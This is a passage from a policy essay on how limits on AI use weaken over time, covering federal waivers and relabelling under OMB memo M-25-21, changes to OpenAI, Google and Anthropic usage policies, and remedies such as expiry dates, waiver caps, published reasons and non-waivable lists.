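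The last way a limit can weaken, as Google's appeal to competition suggests, is that customers move to a less strict supplier. Blanket restrictions are the most vulnerable because a refused customer has nothing to negotiate and may go elsewhere, as the Pentagon did when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. Competition does weaken the case for a ban, but if every supplier acts on that argument, the limit disappears, even if each would have preferred to keep it. Only a rule that binds all of them, such as a statute, can prevent this.

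### Waivers in American rules

US government agencies have their own rules for risky uses of AI, and officials can waive them. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office (OMB) known as M-25-21, requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put them in place or stop using the systems.

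An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard for a particular system if, for example, compliance would "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operation" (quoted in FedScoop, *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Agencies must report waivers to OMB, and OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) includes them in the yearly reporting. Some agencies add conditions. For example, the National Archives allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances" and with a written determination, according to the National Law Review.

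The public record contains hardly any waivers. Agencies reported 445 high-impact uses, 215 of them at the Department of Veterans Affairs (Government Executive, 2026), but after the April deadline FedScoop named only one waiver in use. It excuses a document-search tool at the Energy Department's Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review. The department doesn't class that tool as high-impact, so the requirement may never have applied. There could be more waivers, since several large departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had not posted updated inventories.

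The low waiver count leaves out systems that lost their safeguards by being relabelled. The Environmental Protection Agency changed a records system from high-impact to not high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two versions of Microsoft's Copilot assistant at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. That makes three relabelled systems and one waiver. Copilot may well belong in the lower category, because drafting an email is not a decision about anybody's rights. But relabelling needs no finding about critical operations, and it removes all the safeguards, whereas a waiver removes only the ones it names. If a waiver is harder to get than a new label, officials will tend to choose the label.

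M-25-21 does not cover AI that is part of a national security system, and for autonomous weapons it refers to the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. That directive requires senior officials to review certain weapons before development and again before armed forces use them, but the Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the review for urgent military need. Almost any request can become urgent during a war. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a count of these waivers, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still applies the same standard of urgency as when it wrote the rule.

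### Telling erosion from learning

A limit can also change because the licensor has learned something. The first version of a rule is partly a guess, so a developer that never loosened anything would keep its early mistakes. Few people would call it erosion when Anthropic narrowed its ban on campaign content in 2025. What the Corps learned led it to tighten its rules instead, by abolishing permit 26.

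Three questions help to distinguish a limit that changed because the licensor learned something from one that eroded: whether the licensor recorded its reason at the time, whether the evidence changed or only the pressure did, and whether the licensor would decide an old case the same way today. The last question is useful when a company describes a change as a clarification. If reviewers would still refuse what they refused before, the limit hasn't moved and the new wording needs little defence. If they would now approve it, the recorded reason and the evidence have to justify the difference.

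| Change | Was the reason recorded? | Did the evidence change? | Same decision on an old case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deletes "military and warfare", 2024 | Vaguely, then more fully to journalists | It cited a project it wanted to allow, not new evidence about risk | No, an army could now use ChatGPT for procurement |
| Google drops its weapons pledge, 2025 | Yes, in a public post | Yes about rivals and common standards, no about the harm weapons do | No, it would now weigh a weapon it once ruled out |
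| Anthropic narrows its rule on campaigns, 2025 | Yes, with the new policy | Yes, users showed that it blocked harmless work | No, it now allows policy research |
| Corps names data centres in permit 39, 2026 | Yes, in the published rule | It claimed no new evidence | Yes, they already qualified |
| Energy Department relabels two Copilot tools, 2026 | It did not answer FedScoop | None made public | No, the same tools are now exempt |

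Anthropic's change looks most like learning. Google's is harder to judge. The company gave a clear reason, and the world had changed since 2018, but nothing in its post suggests that AI weapons had become safer or surveillance less harmful. Instead, keeping the limit had become a greater disadvantage, and a company that loosens a limit for that reason should say so.

It is easier to judge honestly whether a limit should change if the people who set it wrote down at the time what would justify changing it. For autonomous weapons, this could be a reliability test. Without such a criterion, a capable lawyer can later produce a reason for nearly any change.

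### Assessing the remedies

The five remedies below protect against different things, and a developer can get some of them wrong in ways that make erosion worse.

Expiry dates help with exceptions because they make permission end unless somebody acts. Nationwide permits last at most five years, and the Corps cannot simply extend them. Biber and Ruhl note that the Corps can let one lapse without a procedure, whereas revoking it requires a public hearing. Yet the Corps kept renewing the coal mining permit. When many people depend on a permission, letting it lapse does so much damage that officials renew it almost automatically, and each renewal is a chance to widen it. Expiry works best when officials deciding on a renewal have to start from records of actual use and consider ending the permission. A developer should not put an expiry date on a ban, because then doing nothing would remove the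 limit.

**Caps on numbers** are the only direct remedy for small uses that add up. They have to count the right thing, since a half-acre limit can still allow damage to a long stretch of a narrow stream. They also have to cover everyone who shares the risk. For translation, the developer could add a yearly limit of 500 people across all agencies of one government. The developer would need monthly reports to know when the agencies were close to the limit, and the agencies could still miscount.

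If a developer caps waivers of a rule at five a year, the sixth request forces it to decide openly whether the rule is still right. But staff may treat five as an allowance to use up, or the sixth request may deserve approval more than the first five did. The developer could let a senior official exceed the cap, as long as it reported publicly when this happened.

Publishing the reasons for each decision makes it harder to stretch a word's meaning unnoticed or to cite a precedent for more than it decided. If the published reasons for the first approval include an isolated network, a ministry without one cannot rely on that approval. Publishing old versions of the rules also helps, and it costs a company almost nothing. Anthropic keeps its superseded usage policies online with their effective dates, so anyone can compare them with the current text. But published reasons can still become boilerplate,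 and the Southern Environmental Law Center's complaint was about published documents. Requiring reviewers to name one fact that would have changed the decision makes it harder for them to copy the last file.

**A second signature from outside the sales team** protects against pressure from a large customer, but only if the second person is free to refuse. Anthropic's clause on government contracts does not specify who in the company decides whether the safeguards are adequate. The American memorandum has a similar weakness. Under it, agencies must choose a chief AI officer to "champion their agency's AI goals", and the same person can waive safeguards, but someone whose job is to promote AI will not always be the best judge of when to exempt it from a test.

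A veto is a weaker check than a required signature because the person who holds it must openly oppose a decision to use it. The Environmental Protection Agency can veto the Corps' permits, but *The Case for Vetoing General Permits Under Section 404(c)* points out that it has never vetoed a general one. The threat of a veto may have improved some permits, but in nearly fifty years one would expect at least one disagreement serious enough to lead to a veto. A developer should therefore require the safety lead's signature before an exception takes effect, so that no answer counts as a refusal. The safety lead's pay and promotion should not depend on the sales team's results.

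**A short list that no one may waive** is the best protection against precedent. Some of the Corps' general conditions work like this. A local engineer can waive other limits, but not the one that bars activities under a nationwide permit from jeopardising an endangered species. OpenAI's and Google's old bans were also lists without exceptions, but neither lasted, so the list needs protection against the company that wrote it. The developer could promise in its contracts to give twelve months' notice before removing an item, and to publish the reason and the name of the executive who approved the removal. It could still remove the item, but customers, staff and legislators would have a year to object before the change took effect.

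The list of uses that are never licensed also has to stay short. A use belongs on it only if no applicant could give a reason that would change the answer. Helping someone build a biological weapon meets that standard, but target selection does not, because a ministry defending three cities against missiles has a case that a careful reviewer might accept. If the developer put targeting on the list and later made an exception for such a ministry, every other item would look negotiable too.
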